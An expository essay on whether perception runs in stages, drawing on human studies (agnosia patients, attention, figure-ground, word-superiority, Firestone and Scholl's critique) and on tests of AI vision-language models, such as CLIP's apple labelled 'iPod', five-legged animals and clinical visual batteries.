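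Clinicians still divide visual agnosia into apperceptive and associative forms. *Assessing higher-order visual functions*, a clinical review, links the associative form to damage, usually towards the front of the left temporal lobe. *Differentiation of Types of Visual Agnosia Using EEG* links the apperceptive form to earlier parts of the visual cortex, but notes growing recognition that vision can fail at any of many steps.

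H.J.A., a patient whom the British psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied for years after his stroke, did not fit neatly into Lissauer's scheme. He could copy drawings accurately without recognising them, and describe from memory what many objects looked like. By that scheme, he should have had associative agnosia. But overlapping drawings confused him badly, and he did no worse with silhouettes than with line drawings, even though silhouettes leave out the inner detail that helps most people. Humphreys and Riddoch concluded that he could see the parts of an object but had trouble combining them into a whole, and called his condition *integrative* agnosia.

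H.J.A.'s case therefore supports a distinct organising process somewhere between registering features and knowing what they mean, but it also gives a reason to doubt that this process is independent of memory. *Making Memories* reports that his drawings of objects from memory slowly got worse over the years. This is probably because visual memories need good perception to stay accurate.

Patients like this show that parts of perception can fail separately, but they are weaker evidence about the order of those parts. If organising has to come before recognising, anyone who can't organise shapes should also be unable to recognise objects. L.G., a 24-year-old man who has had agnosia since childhood, is close to an exception. *Preserved local but disrupted contextual figure-ground influences* reports that he matched simple features without error and named 45 of 54 drawings in a standard test,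 which is in the normal range. But he scored only 12.5 out of 30 on a test that required him to put together the scattered pieces of an object in his mind.

L.G. may be able to organise an intact drawing well enough to recognise it, or he may identify it from one telling part, so we can't safely conclude that he recognises objects without organising them. Another patient, A.C., shows how effective such a workaround can be. He said he used colour to work out what natural objects were. In an experiment in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, he named all of a set of everyday objects in their natural colours, though slowly. When the researchers masked the colours, he named only 15%, while healthy people still named them all.

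A.C. identified the right category using very little information about shape. So there is more than one route from the eye to a category, and a person can switch routes when one is blocked. This fits a network of partly independent processes better than a single line of stages, where a failure at one stage should stop all the later ones.

### Does selecting come first?

In the textbook scheme, attention first picks out part of the scene. Psychologists argued for decades about whether this is right. In 1958 Donald Broadbent proposed *early selection*, in which people filter what they hear by simple physical properties, such as which ear a voice reaches, and only then work out what the selected voice means. In 1963 Anthony and Diana Deutsch proposed *late selection*, in which people process the meaning of everything and select only what to act on or remember.

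When people repeated aloud a message played in one ear, about a third noticed their own name in the other. That is too many for a perfect early filter, but too few if everyone processes everything. Anne Treisman suggested that the filter weakens the unattended message without blocking it. In the 1990s Nilli Lavie proposed a compromise that many psychologists now accept in some form, in which selection happens early when the main task is demanding and late when it leaves capacity to spare. If so, selection has no fixed place in the sequence.

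*A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* (Treisman and Gelade, 1980) reverses part of the textbook order for vision. It proposes that people register separate features, such as colour and shape, without focused attention. They need to attend to one item after another when they have to combine features to identify an object, such as a red circle among red squares and green circles. In this theory, some analysis comes before selection, and people organise features by selecting an item.

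Much of the evidence was that such searches take longer with every extra item, but both serial and parallel models can produce that pattern. Townsend lists Treisman's work among the research that preferred a serial interpretation partly because it seemed simpler. Treisman's distinction between single and combined features may be right even if people don't attend to the items one by one.

Some EEG studies have reported very early effects of attention. *Is that a belt or a snake?* describes one in which looking for animals or for man-made objects changed the brain's response about 60 ms after a picture appeared. This would mean that knowledge of a category affects the start of visual processing. But the researchers acknowledge that their pictures of animals and man-made objects probably still differed in basic visual properties, such as the balance of fine and coarse detail. People looking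 for animals may have been tuned to that balance rather than to the category.

People can also attend to a kind of thing without attending to a place. *Object detection in natural scenes* reports that these two forms of attention independently affect how well people find objects in photographs. Someone looking for a person therefore already has the category "person" in mind when she selects, although that category is supposed to be the result of interpreting.

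### Do people organise before they interpret?

Grill-Spector and Kanwisher (2003) tested the intuitive idea that a viewer must separate an object from the background before interpreting it. In *Visual Recognition*, a manuscript published in *Psychological Science* in 2005, they flashed pictures for varying lengths of time. In one task, people said whether a picture contained an object. In another they gave the object's ordinary category, such as car or house, and in a third its exact identity, such as a Porsche.

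Grill-Spector and Kanwisher found no flash of a picture that was long enough for people to detect an object but too short for them to categorise it. Such flashes should exist if people detect an object before they categorise it. People were as accurate at categorising as at detecting, and only exact identification needed more time. When people did both tasks on the same picture, they were more likely to succeed at one if they succeeded at the other. The researchers concluded that separating an object from its background and categorising it may be the same process. If so, a staged explanation would merge organising with the first part of interpreting.

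Two groups challenged the result in 2008. Michael Mack and colleagues found that turning objects upside down made people worse at categorising them but did not significantly affect detection. Degrading the pictures also hurt categorisation more than detection. Researchers at the Temporal Dynamics Learning Center have since regarded the two abilities as separable, as the title of the centre's *Knowing An Object Is There Does Not Necessarily Mean You Know What* indicates.

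Jeffrey Bowers and Keely Jones found that people were as fast at categorising an object as at detecting it when they had to tell dogs from buses, but slower at categorising when they had to tell dogs from cats. Telling a dog from a bus needs only a crude impression of shape. Grill-Spector and Kanwisher, using categories such as people and cars, had also found that success at one task was linked to success at the other. In *Decoupling Object Detection and Categorization* (2010), Mack and Thomas Palmeri tested this link with more similar categories, such as dogs and birds, and found that viewers often detected an object without being able to categorise it.

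These experiments make a strong case that detecting and categorising are different abilities. *Object Localization Does Not Imply Awareness of Object Category* takes a similar view, that the two occur together for intact objects but not always for degraded ones. This doesn't show that detecting is an earlier stage, because it could also be an easier decision based on the same stream of evidence, just as seeing that a page has print on it takes less light than reading it.

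The order in which people recognize broad and narrow categories varies between experiments. Eleanor Rosch and colleagues found in the 1970s that people are quickest with mid-level categories such as "dog", and slower with broad ones such as "animal". Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009), in *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, found the opposite with natural scenes and a task that demanded quick responses. People took 40 to 65 ms longer to decide that an animal was a bird or a dog than to decide that it was an animal. The delay disappeared when none of the other pictures contained animals, which again suggests that the speed of categorization depends on the alternatives.

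In a direct test reported by Brown University (2015), Thomas Serre and colleagues changed how easy the categories were to tell apart. The advantage shifted from broad categories to narrower ones. Serre concluded that the categories don't occur in sequence, though he allowed that there may be some underlying hierarchy.

Mack and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2009 by making people respond at a signal, sometimes before they were ready. People began to do better than chance at "bird" and "blue jay" at about the same time, then improved faster at "bird". If "bird" were a stage before "blue jay", there should have been a short period in which they did better than chance only at "bird". People answered "bird" more quickly because they gathered enough evidence for it sooner, not because it was an earlier stage.

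The most direct evidence against organising before interpreting comes from Mary Peterson's work on *figure and ground*. When two areas share a border, people usually see one (the figure) as having the shape and the other (the ground) as continuing behind it. Older theories held that viewers settle which is which before comparing the shape with memory. Peterson and colleagues found that when a border outlined a familiar object on one side, such as the silhouette of a woman, people tended to see that side as the figure. The effect weakened when they turned the display upside down, which keeps the geometry but makes the object harder to recognise. *Typical viewpoints of objects are better detected than atypical ones* notes that the effect appeared even when a display lasted 28 ms before another pattern covered it.

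So memory of what objects look like can help determine what counts as an object. Defenders of stages could add an early, unconscious comparison with memory and keep the rest of the sequence. The sequence would then begin with something like interpreting, much as RexNet does.

*Typical viewpoints* concludes more broadly that psychologists should update the serial model of vision, or replace it with one in which information goes back and forth. The research behind it found that people detect good examples of a type of scene more easily than bad ones, even when they only have to tell a real scene from a scrambled picture. The researchers say that information about the category affects detection, but they don't claim that people finish categorising first.

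Learning may connect the levels too. In *Perceptual expertise improves category detection in natural scenes*, Reeder, Stein and Peelen (2015) tested 34 self-described car experts. Those who were better at telling similar cars apart were also better at spotting cars in photographs of streets and other scenes, but no better at spotting people. This correlation fits the view that telling things apart and finding them draw on some of the same visual knowledge, though it can't rule out that the keenest participants tried harder when looking for cars.

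### Can people report how they perceive?

Asking people may not settle the order. Zhang and Lim's interview participants readily mentioned shrillness or a questioning tone when they explained how they had judged a voice, but this does not show that those cues produced the judgement.

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In their best-known demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were actually identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, shoppers talked about the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

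Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people infer a likely reason from their general beliefs about what causes such choices. In related experiments, observers who only heard a description of the situation guessed much the same reasons as the participants gave. If an outsider can produce the same report, the report is poor evidence that people have private access to their own mental processes. People can still be right about their reasons when the actual cause is one that most people would guess.

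Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experimenters learn what influenced people by comparing groups, while each participant sees only one condition and has nothing to compare it with. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may not have been the immediate cause of the shoppers' choices. If the shoppers looked from left to right and preferred the latest pair unless it seemed worse, they were choosing by comparing quality, and they were correct to deny that they chose a pair because it was on the right.

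In the most useful reply, from 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that reports are fairly trustworthy when people say what they are thinking during a task, and much less so when they explain afterwards why they did something. Later work gives some support to the idea that the method of questioning matters. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked for their reasons. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the procedure in 2013, a trained interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had chosen. Those participants noticed 80% of the switches.

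Even careful interviewing can recover only what a person was aware of at some point. Choosing between two faces takes seconds, long enough to look back and forth and think about them. But recognizing a cat takes a fraction of a second, and the steps psychologists argue about are tens of milliseconds apart. A listener can truthfully report that a voice sounded shrill and surprised, but she can't tell which impression came first or whether the shrillness made her hear surprise.

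## How does meaning change what is perceived, in people and in machines?

A listener may not be able to tell whether shrillness made her hear surprise in a voice or hearing surprise made the voice seem shrill. Psychologists have studied the second possibility since the 1940s, usually by giving people brief, faint or ambiguous evidence and varying what they expect.

### Playing cards in the wrong colour

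Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, flashed playing cards at 28 students. Some cards had the wrong colour for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each card appeared for 10 ms at first, then for increasingly longer, up to one second, until the student named it correctly twice in a row.

Students needed 28 ms on average to recognise a normal card and 114 ms to recognise a trick card, such as a red six of spades. They had recognised every normal card by 350 ms, but still failed to recognise about a tenth of the trick cards after a second. All but one of the 28 students mistook a trick card for an ordinary one at least once before getting it right. They called the red six of spades the six of spades or the six of hearts, often with considerable confidence.

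Half the students also reported a compromise color for the red trick cards, such as purple, or "lighter than black, blacker than red". Only 15% did so for normal red cards, which had the same paint, so the paint can't fully explain these reports.

The students' expectations changed quickly. Those who began with a trick card needed 360 ms to recognise it, but after two or three trick cards, students needed only 84 ms for the next. Seeing normal cards first didn't help, so the improvement probably came from more than practice with the equipment.

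In 1957 Jerome Bruner turned such findings into a theory of *perceptual readiness*. He argued that perceiving something always means categorising it, and that some categories come to mind more readily than others because of what a person expects or needs. The more readily a category comes to mind, the less evidence the person requires, the worse the fit she accepts, and the more easily she overlooks a category that fits better. Bruner also suggested that people first form a rough category, then search for cues that would settle it, and then become less open to cues that don't fit. RexNet's first guess and its later search for important moments are closer to Bruner's order than to the textbook sequence of selecting, organising and interpreting.

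### A loaf, a drum and a mailbox

In 1975 Stephen Palmer tested whether a scene affects how well people identify an object. They looked at a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then named an object that appeared very briefly. A loaf fits the kitchen and a drum doesn't. A mailbox doesn't fit either, but the American kind with a rounded top looks rather like a loaf. ShortCutsTV (2017), a website with teaching materials for psychology, gives the results for 64 students:

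| Scene before the object | Objects named correctly |
|---|---|
| One that suited the object | 83% |
| None | 63% |
| One that didn't suit it | 49% |
| One that didn't suit it but suited a similar-looking object | 40% |

Bayes' rule describes how a sensible viewer would combine the scene with the shape:

final odds = odds from the scene × odds from the shape

Suppose a viewer glimpses a rounded oblong, a shape that is twice as likely to come from a mailbox as from bread. In a kitchen, though, she is four times as likely to come across bread as a mailbox. The odds of bread are 4/1 × 1/2 = 2/1, so "bread" wins by 2 to 1, although the shape counts against it. If a longer look made the shape favour "mailbox" by 20 to 1, the odds of bread would fall to 4/1 × 1/20 = 1/5, and "mailbox" would win by 5 to 1. Something similar may have happened with the trick cards, which people could usually identify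 once they had seen enough. (The rule in this simple form assumes that being in a kitchen doesn't change what loaves and mailboxes look like.)

The calculation gives the right answer but doesn't show where in the mind the multiplication happens. The kitchen might make the oblong look more like bread, or the oblong might look the same as it would anywhere else and the viewer might conclude that it was probably bread. Palmer's results fit both accounts, because anyone who saw only a vague oblong after seeing a kitchen could make a good guess.

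In 1998, Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson removed the benefit of guessing by having people choose between two objects that either both suited the scene or both didn't. The advantage for suitable objects disappeared, which makes it quite likely that much of Palmer's effect came from guessing.

### Why a letter is easier to see in a word

Gerald Reicher had already found a context effect in 1969 that survives this kind of control. He flashed a word such as WORK and asked whether the last letter had been D or K. Both letters complete a word, so the first three letters don't favour either answer. People still identified the K more accurately in WORK than alone or in a jumble of letters, a result known as the *word-superiority effect*. According to Princeton University's course slides *Language Processing*, the effect also occurs with pronounceable non-words such as MAVE.

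*An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1981) explains the effect with a network of simple detectors in three layers, for letter strokes, letters and words. Each detector excites those consistent with it and inhibits those inconsistent with it. When WORK appears, the detectors for its strokes excite the detectors for W, O, R and K, which excite the word detector for WORK before any of them is fully active. The word detector then excites the four letter detectors in return, which makes each letter easier to identify.

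In simplified form:

input to a letter = evidence from its strokes + strength of feedback × activity of the word

The strokes of a K shown alone might give the detector for K an input of 0.20. If the same strokes appear in WORK, the detector for WORK has an activity of 0.5 and the feedback strength is 0.3, the total input to the K detector is 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. MAVE has no detector of its own, but it partly activates the detectors for HAVE, GAVE and SAVE, which all support the A, the V and the E.

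The model also predicts that context will help more when the surrounding letters appear earlier or for longer, because the word detectors then have more time to send activity back. Rumelhart and McClelland (1982) confirmed this in a series of experiments.

This account explains precisely how a whole can supply evidence for its own parts. But the word detectors store spellings, not meanings, so the effect doesn't show that a word's meaning changes how its letters look. The effect also may not require feedback. The psychologist Dominic Massaro argued that people could assess the letters and the context separately and combine them only when they decide, much as in the bread example.

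### A rough guess from a blurred image

The neuroscientist Moshe Bar proposed that the brain uses a blurred version of an image to guess what it shows. *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses* explains that the coarse information in an image carries outlines, while the fine information carries edges and details. In Bar's account, a fast pathway takes the coarse information to the *orbitofrontal cortex*, a region just above the eyes, where it prompts a few guesses. A blurred dome on a stalk, for instance, might be an umbrella, a mushroom or a lamp. The orbitofrontal cortex sends these guesses to the areas in the temporal lobe that recognise objects, which then have fewer possibilities to check against the details.

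To test this, Bar and colleagues combined a brain scan that shows where activity occurs with one that shows when. Pictures with coarse information activated the orbitofrontal cortex 50 ms before the recognition areas, according to *The neural bases of spatial frequency processing during scene perception*. *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience* adds that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex became linked with activity in early visual areas at about 85 ms and in the recognition areas at about 135 ms. Pictures with only fine detail didn't produce these links.

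The timing fits Bar's proposal well, but it doesn't establish that the early activity contained a guess or that the recognition areas needed it. To show this, researchers would have to disrupt the early activity and find that recognition got worse.

### Words that reveal hidden pictures

Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward asked in 2013 whether hearing a word can help people see something they would otherwise miss. They showed a picture of an object, such as a pumpkin, to one eye and rapidly changing patterns to the other. This procedure, called *continuous flash suppression*, can keep a picture out of awareness for some time. Before each trial, people heard the name of the object, the name of a different object or a burst of noise. They then reported whether they had seen any picture.

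People who hear "pumpkin" might simply become more willing to answer yes. Lupyan and Ward therefore measured *sensitivity*, or d′, which takes false alarms into account:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is answering yes when there is a picture, and a false alarm is answering yes when there isn't. The function z converts each rate into units of standard deviation. Someone with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If a word only makes her more willing to answer yes, she might have 84% hits and 50% false alarms, and d′ would stay at about 1 − 0 = 1. If hits rise to 84% while false alarms stay at 31%, d′ rises to about 1.5.

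Lupyan and Ward found that, compared with noise, the right name raised sensitivity and the wrong name lowered it. Another experiment used the words "square" and "circle" with a range of shapes between the two, and the effect depended on how closely the shape matched the word. This suggests that a word brings to mind what the object looks like as well as facts about it.

### Does thinking change seeing?

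Many such findings may reflect a change in what people report rather than in what they see. In 1947 Bruner and Cecile Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size. Later researchers could repeat the result only when people judged the coins from memory.

Firestone and Scholl (2016) argued in *Cognition does not affect perception* that this kind of problem is general. They said that none of the hundreds of experiments on the subject provides compelling evidence that beliefs, desires, emotions or language directly change what people see. People may judge or remember differently, or attend to something else, and these changes can look like changes in seeing.

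Firestone and Scholl's neatest test comes from a mistake about the painter El Greco. Some critics wrongly attributed his elongated figures to an eye defect that made everything look stretched to him. The defect would have stretched his view of the canvas too, so the two distortions would have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning to a report that a room looks darker to people who have just thought about something unethical they did. The original participants rated the room's brightness with a number, whereas Firestone and Scholl had people choose a matching patch of grey. If everything looked darker, the patches should have looked darker too, and the effect should have vanished. The effect remained, so it wasn't caused by a change in how dark things looked.

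They collected other cases in which a simple change to the experiment gave a different explanation:

- People who wore a heavy backpack rated a hill as steeper. When the researchers explained that the backpack held monitoring equipment, the effect disappeared. The participants had apparently been giving the answer they thought the experiment called for.
- People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be further away. They did this when the researchers told them to take non-visual factors into account, but not when the question was how far away the target looked.
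- A photograph of a Black face looked darker than one of a White face with the same average brightness. It still looked darker when Firestone and Scholl blurred both photographs so much that most people thought the two faces had the same race. Differences in the pictures themselves, such as the shading, could therefore account for the effect.
- People identified words to do with morality, such as "illegal", more accurately than other words. But the moral words were also related to one another, so each could bring the next to mind. Words for clothing showed the same advantage.

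Shifts of attention can also make it look as if thought changes how vision works. Most people can deliberately change which side of a drawn wire cube seems to be in front. They do it by attending to a different corner, which Firestone and Scholl compare to moving one's eyes. Both change the input to vision, but not how vision processes it.

Firestone and Scholl thought memory could explain Lupyan and Ward's result. Hearing "pumpkin" might activate a stored memory of how pumpkins look, helping people recognise faint traces they would otherwise have dismissed. This is plausible, but they had no follow-up experiment on hidden pictures to support it, although they had follow-ups for the backpacks and the moral words. They also had one for a related finding, that people search faster for a blocky symbol when told to think of it as a "2". That advantage disappeared when the target stayed on the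 screen during the search, so that nobody had to remember it.

The journal published *Cognition does not affect perception* with 34 commentaries. Lupyan replied that an effect that works through attention or memory can still be perceptual, since attention and memory may be how knowledge changes what people see. Vinson, Abney and colleagues (2017), in *Perception, As You Make It*, objected that Firestone and Scholl treat vision as if it worked without context.

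In later experiments, the effect of words has looked fairly robust, though perhaps narrower than Lupyan and Ward thought. Forder, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Colour Terms Affect Detection of Colour and Colour-Associated Objects*, repeated the procedure and extended it to colours. People were worse at detecting a hidden picture after hearing the wrong name than after hearing the right one, but they were not clearly better after the right name than after noise. Paffen, Sahakian and colleagues (2021), in *Unpredictive linguistic verbal cues accelerate congruent visual targets into awareness*, found that a matching word sped up detection even when the words didn't predict which picture would follow. This makes it less likely that people were deliberately using the word as a hint.

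Attending to a particular place doesn't seem to explain the effect either. Lupyan and Spivey (2010) found in *Making the Invisible Visible* that hearing a letter's name made people more sensitive to the letter when it flashed, and that the benefit was no smaller when they didn't know where it would appear. Seeing the letter beforehand didn't help.

Memory is harder to rule out. Lupyan and Ward argued that people don't process the meaning of hidden pictures, so a spoken word couldn't help by priming that meaning. Firestone and Scholl cited evidence that people do process meaning during suppression. Heyman and Moors (2014) found no sign of this with written words. Frequent words became visible no sooner than infrequent or invented ones, although the researchers did find the known advantage of upright faces over upside-down ones with the same equipment. This weakens one version of the memory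 explanation, but a spoken word could still activate a memory of what the object looks like.

Firestone and Scholl make a strong case about the studies of backpacks and morality, but a weaker one about the studies of words. Much of the remaining dispute is over where seeing ends and recognition begins. If the word "pumpkin" prepares a visual memory that later combines with a faint image, psychologists may disagree about whether to call the result seeing or recognition.

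A one-way sequence of stages is hard to defend on either view. Firestone and Scholl accept that the brain sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones, as Bar proposed, but they don't think this shows that thought changes sight, because most brain areas have several functions. They also accept Mary Peterson's finding that people tend to see familiar shapes as the figure rather than the background. They attribute this to vision being sensitive to familiar outlines, because knowing what an upside-down shape is doesn't restore the effect. So even if beliefs and desires never change what people see, memories of shapes can still affect how they organise a picture, and a kitchen scene can lead them to report seeing bread.

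### Reading the label on an apple

AI image systems can also give answers that an object's appearance doesn't support. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI studied CLIP, a model that classifies an image by picking the caption that best matches it. CLIP gave a green apple an 85.6% probability of being a Granny Smith. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%.

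CLIP classified the apple as an iPod because it gave too much weight to one piece of bottom-up evidence, the writing on the label, and too little to the rest. The error looks like language overriding vision, but the label was part of the picture and CLIP had no prior expectation of an iPod. The closest human parallel is the colour-naming task, in which a conflicting word slows people down. A person who saw the apple would also read the label, but would know that a label can be wrong.

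### A puma with five legs

Expectation better explains a failure in newer systems. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed one detail in pictures of well-known things, such as giving a puma a fifth leg or an Adidas logo a fourth stripe. They then put neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", to vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text.

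The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set, their average accuracy was 17.05%:

| What the models had to judge | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Legs on animals with one too many | 2.1% |
| Rows and columns on altered game boards | 2.3% |
| Parts of altered car and shoe logos | 6.1% |
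| Stars and stripes on altered flags | 9.3% |
| Shapes in the odd cell of a patterned grid | 22.4% |
| Pieces on altered chessboards | 26.3% |
| Optical illusions, original and altered | 50.9% |

The illusion questions had yes-or-no answers, so 50.9% is about chance. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the full test.

Vision-language models are often poor at counting, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with expectation. The perfect score on unaltered pictures doesn't rule this out, because a model that recognises a puma can answer "four" without counting. However, 75.7% of the answers to the altered pictures were what one would expect of the unaltered version, which is a stronger reason to blame expectation. Removing the background reduced that share to 35.1% and more than doubled accuracy, to 38.1%. Writing the subject's name, such as "Adidas",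 on the picture lowered accuracy by two to six percentage points.

The patterned grids suggest that the problem isn't limited to famous objects. Vo and colleagues invented these grids, so the models couldn't have learned the correct count beforehand, but 56% of the wrong answers still followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. A model can apparently form an expectation from the picture itself, as Palmer's participants did from the kitchen.

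Telling the models to rely only on the image helped very little, and giving them examples of other altered pictures didn't help. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the two families Vo and colleagues compared. Two models trained specifically to count averaged 36%. GPT-5 and Grok 4, then new, made the same kind of mistake. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these figures for 2025 models are poor evidence of how often current ones fail. But they do show that a model can recognise an object correctly and then report a property that the object in the picture doesn't have.

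### Is this the same phenomenon as in people?

The case of the five-legged puma is much like that of the red six of spades. In both, the answer describes a normal puma or a normal card, so someone who saw only the answer would have no reason to suspect a problem.

But the students made most of their errors when they had only a few hundredths of a second to look, and they usually got the card right with more time. A model has the whole picture throughout. More reasoning helped the models up to a point, but their accuracy levelled off at about 40% and then fell. The students also adapted after two or three trick cards, whereas several examples of altered pictures didn't improve the models' answers. People and models are therefore similar mainly in the errors they make, and much less in how they recover from them.

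The design of some models also helps show whether an expectation changes the visual information or only how it is used, which is very hard to determine in people. Many vision-language models have an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model, which uses those numbers to answer a question. If the encoder has no access to the question, neither the question nor anything the language model has learned about pumas can change what the encoder extracts.

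Vo and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the number of legs from the output of such encoders, and it was right 95.26% of the time. So the encoders seem to have registered the extra leg, and the error came later. In Firestone and Scholl's terms, this would be closer to a mistake in judgement than to a change in seeing. However, outside researchers can't inspect the encoders of commercial models such as Gemini and GPT, so the probe can't have tested the five models in the table. It also shows only that the encoders' output contained the information, and the language model may have had no good way to use it. Other models process images and text together from an early point, and their design doesn't show whether such an error is one of seeing or of judgement.

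A prompt can also change which evidence a model relies on. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models with pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, they could move the share that matched the shape from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt. People choose the shape about 96% of the time. Since the picture stayed the same, this is a top-down influence on the answer. In a model with a separate encoder, though, the prompt changes how much each kind of evidence counts but not the evidence itself.

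### When the category supplies the cue

Suppose someone shows a model the five-legged puma and asks what it is and why. The model answers that it is a puma because it has four legs, a tawny coat and a long tail. The category is correct, and the coat and tail may well come from the picture. But the picture shows five legs, so the model probably inferred "four legs" from the category, using what it has learned about pumas. The explanation still presents all three features as reasons for the category.

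Reading the list would not reveal this mistake, because a model that had counted four legs on an ordinary puma would produce the same list. To find it, someone has to change the number of legs while keeping the animal recognisable, then ask the model again. If it still reports four legs when the picture shows three or five, the cue came from the category. An engineer could run the same test on a voice by making an angry recording quieter and checking whether the explanation still lists "loud".

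The bread is a harder case, because the viewer can describe the oblong accurately and still give a misleading explanation. A list that runs from "rounded top" and "oblong" to "bread" omits the kitchen, which determined the answer. It also presents the shape as a reason for "bread", although the shape favoured "mailbox" by 2 to 1. To explain the answer faithfully, the viewer would have to say that the object looked more like a mailbox but was in a kitchen.

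## Do AI models show the same order of visual abilities as people?

In the human scheme, high-level vision builds on the low and middle levels, so someone who does badly with lines and shapes should also do badly at recognising objects. Vision-language models may not follow this pattern, since a model can recognise a five-legged puma but miscount its legs. Researchers can check by giving AI models the tests that clinicians use on people with brain damage.

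### A neurologist's tests for AI

Between August and November 2024, Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland gave 51 visual tests, with 1,586 stimuli in all, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were then among the strongest vision-language models. They published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries, including one by Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch, the psychologists who studied H.J.A. The other 22 came from a toolbox of images based on well-known psychology experiments.

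Tangtartharakul and Storrs sorted the tests by level:

| Level of vision | Examples of what the models had to judge |
|---|---|
| Low | Are these two lines the same length? Is the gap in these two circles in the same place? |
| Mid | Which of these drawings contains this figure? Which three letters overlap here? |
| High | What is this a silhouette of? Which picture shows the same object from another angle? |

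The comparison between the models and healthy adults used published scores for 24 tests and new scores from 60 people for the other 27. Clinicians usually consider a patient impaired on a test if the score is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. For example, if healthy adults average 90% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the cut-off is 80%.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fell below the cut-off on 18 of the 50 tests for which it could be calculated, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 16. Most of these tests measured low- or mid-level vision. On the high-level tests, the models did slightly better than people on average. All three had much the same strengths and weaknesses, so the pattern wasn't specific to one company's model.

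Letters are the clearest example. The models named three separate letters about as well as people did, but were considerably less accurate when the same kinds of letters overlapped.

Storrs says in University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes and patterns. But such patients usually have trouble recognising objects as well. Some people reportedly recognise real objects yet struggle with geometric shapes or overlapping figures, a pattern Storrs calls "incredibly rare". People who lose only some visual abilities more often lose the ability to deal with complex things such as faces.

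We would expect this rarity if human recognition normally relies on the simpler abilities. It also lets us assume, for example, that a person who can name a bear from its silhouette can almost certainly tell which of two lines is longer. In 2024, the same assumption about an AI model would often have been wrong.

### Do the tests measure stages?

Tangtartharakul and Storrs warn that their sorting of tests into levels isn't precise or a ground truth. They based it on what the tests' creators intended, their own judgement, and an informal survey of 11 other vision scientists. Some tests could plausibly belong to a different level. For example, naming an object from a dotted outline counts as mid-level because the viewer has to join the dots, but the viewer also has to know what the object is.

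A bigger problem is that most of the naming tests were in the high-level group, while many of the low-level tests asked for a comparison. The result might therefore mean that the models were good at naming and bad at comparing, regardless of the level of vision tested.

In the test of line length, for instance, each line was in a separate image, so a model could register both lengths correctly and then fail to compare them. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It describes tests that required models to compare two images, jump from one clue to the next, or follow a contour. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, failed these tests, even models that had done well on earlier tests of basic vision.

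A few of the tests also reward answering like a person rather than answering correctly. In one, the model sees a circle partly covered by a square and has to choose whether a whole circle or a circle with a bite taken out looks more like it. People choose the whole circle because they see the circle as continuing behind the square. All three models did worse than chance, so they must have preferred the bitten circle. This differs from how people organise a picture, but it doesn't necessarily mean the models couldn't see the shape, because the bitten circle closely matches the part that is visible.

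The instructions may also have been a problem. By the researchers' description, they used the same prompt for all 11 tests from one battery, telling the model to find the option that contained a particular line drawing. This suits a test of embedded figures but makes little sense for a test about the slant of a dot pattern. Each of the 11 tests also had only five questions, so a single mistake lowered the score by 20 percentage points.

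These problems make it hard to say at which level the models failed. They cast less doubt on the finding that the models' abilities were uneven in a way that people's rarely are. The overlapping letters are particularly good evidence of this, because the model has to give the same type of answer whether or not the letters overlap.

### What newer models can do

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the full battery with 2026 models. Other tests show that the gap has closed in some places, though they don't use comparable human norms.

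*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five competing models on 55 benchmarks. Astra was the best of the six on every ability below. The human scores come from the benchmarks, so different people took different tests.

| Ability | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
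| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions or across several views | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

Astra matches people at spatial reasoning, which includes some of the skills that models used to struggle with, and falls furthest short in recognition. Recognition almost certainly hasn't got worse since 2024, even though the order appears to have reversed. Rasheed and colleagues deliberately favoured benchmarks that current models haven't mastered, and a hard recognition test can easily produce a lower score than an easier spatial one. The difference between the two rows therefore depends on the choice of questions as well as on the model.

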